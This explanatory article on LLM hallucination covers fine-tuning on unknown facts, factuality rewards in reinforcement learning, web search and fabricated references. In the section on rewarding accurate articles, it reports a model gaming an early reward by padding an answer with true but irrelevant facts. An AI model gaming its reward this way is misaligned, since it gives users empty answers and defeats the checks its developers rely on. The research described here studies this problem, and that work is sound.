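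By November 2026 the lowest hallucination rates had fallen a long way. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this unreleased Google model had the lowest rate on an updated version of the test among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definition of the rate is unchanged and the model was right on exactly 45%, it was wrong on about 2.3% of all questions and left about 53% unanswered. It could probably have answered some of those correctly. For every 100 questions on which a model is 60% sure, declining to answer prevents 40 errors but gives up 60 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader, since someone checking a drug dose will want the model to be surer before it answers than someone checking a football score.

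### Teaching a model new facts

Developers could try fine-tuning a model on the facts it is missing. Gekhman and colleagues tested how this affects what a model has already learned.

The researchers first sorted questions by how well the PaLM 2 base model could answer them. For each question, they prompted the model with ten different sets of four solved examples. With each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples at a temperature of 0.5.

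| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

About 36% of the questions were unknown. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of questions and tested them on other questions. They stopped training some copies when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and trained others for 50 passes. The next table gives the accuracy of copies trained on a single category of question.

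| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the highly known questions right. The base model had always answered these correctly under greedy decoding, so the new errors were on facts it had originally known. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar loss when they continued training a finished model on new fictional people.

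The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared as it learned them. A straight line describes the relationship well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. A model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, the formula gives 36.4%, slightly worse than if it had learned nothing.

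Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of this harm, but either remedy leaves the model without the new facts. The experiment measured accuracy on short questions that always called for an answer, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned models would have abstained if they had learned how.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two later findings that help explain the damage. After fine-tuning, a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. Newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. So if human writers supply polished biographies of players who rarely appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model may learn to write polished biographies whenever a name is unfamiliar. The same imitation could help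 readers if the examples paired unfamiliar names with "I have no record of this player". To create such examples, developers have to find out which names are unfamiliar to each model, for instance by sampling its answers as Gekhman and colleagues did.

### Rewarding accurate articles

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so it doesn't require human writers to supply facts the model lacks. But choosing a reward is difficult. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only factual precision, their model learned to write much shorter, less detailed responses.

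When an early version of the reward also counted detail, the model found another way to score well, by listing true facts that had little to do with the person it was asked about. Leon Wildes is an immigration attorney best known for representing John Lennon in a deportation case. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

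Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the response, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first part is close to factual precision, and the second grows with the number of supported claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the response better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The developers use λ and μ to set the weights of detail and overall quality. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

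This reward sets a confidence threshold without stating one. Suppose that λ is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), that the logarithm is natural, and that a biography already has 19 supported claims and no others. One more supported claim would add about 0.007 to the first two parts, while an unsupported one would subtract about 0.045. Adding the claim therefore pays only if the chance that it is supported exceeds

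0.0452 ÷ (0.0452 + 0.0073) ≈ 0.86

With only four claims so far, the threshold would be 0.72. An invented birthday falls far below either threshold. A larger λ lowers the threshold and produces longer articles with more errors.

The researchers trained on 7,000 questions that a language model had written. For 3,000 of them, they sampled ten responses each and fine-tuned the model on the most accurate. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. Checking the claims in one response had taken about two minutes, too slow for training, so they ran the steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

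The hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six sets of prompts, including the FActScore biographies. The responses also contained 23% more supported claims, so the model did not become more accurate simply by giving less detail. A judging model preferred the new responses to the original model's more than half the time. However, the researchers used the same method, VeriScore, for both training and evaluation. They evaluated with its original version, but both versions follow the same steps, so some of the gain may come from claims that the method wrongly accepts.

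If the training didn't supply the additional facts, the original model had presumably learned them but left them out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this idea into its reward. It rewards a response for including facts from a checklist and for making claims that another model judges true. The researchers prepare the checklist before training to avoid web searches during training. The checklist covers correct facts that the base model can already state, so a model earns no checklist reward for adding a birth date it never learned.

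*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* and other work use different rewards for long answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with the VeriScore reward and with a binary reward based on checking responses against retrieved documents. Suppose a binary reward is 1 for a response without errors and 0 otherwise. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, receives a 1 36% of the time. One with ten such claims receives it 60% of the time, so this reward strongly favors short articles. Training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which limits how much the articles shorten.

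### What search changes

With web search, the program adds text from web pages to the prefix. The model may then be able to copy a birth date it never learned. Search therefore helps most where the model's memory is weakest, as with the biographies in OpenAI's tests.

A search for Tarnbeck would find no player of that name, which is useful evidence, but the assistant still has to abstain or say that it found nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess after a failed search just as it does without one. Some questions have no findable answer, which is why, according to Kalai and colleagues, accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model and however good its search.

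Even when a search for a real player returns results, the article can still be wrong. One website may count 64 league appearances and another 71 in all competitions, and a model can easily write that the player made 71 league appearances. A page may also be wrong, out of date or about a namesake. Even when the source is real, the model may write something the source doesn't support. In the HalluHard tests, models with search usually cited papers that existed, but much of what they wrote was not in those papers.

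### References that exist and numbers that don't

In November 2026, news reports said that the newest models almost never invent references. The claim comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), in which two Stanford researchers repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely produced fake references, though they add that some models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their charts as showing that the best models' rate of fake references is at or near zero.

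Queen and Zou class a finding as "expired" if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. If they measure the effect as the share of fake references, a finding could count as expired while the trend still shows up to 11% of references being fake, and individual models can be well above the trend.

The evidence from published papers is worse, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford result because those papers came out before the newest models. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Courts have seen a similar increase. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Such counts also rise when more lawyers use AI and when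 more people look for the mistakes, so they are weak evidence of any model's error rate.

The improvement in references probably doesn't extend fully to dates and statistics. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche domains, along with invented names of software packages, as "weakened" rather than expired. References are also easier to get right than the details in a footballer's article, because they usually appear on more web pages and a model writing a literature review can cite only famous works. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested couldn't choose the papers, and they almost always failed to name a little-cited paper's authors. An article about a particular player is closer to that test, since the model can leave out his birth date or appearances but can't substitute those of a player it has learned more about.
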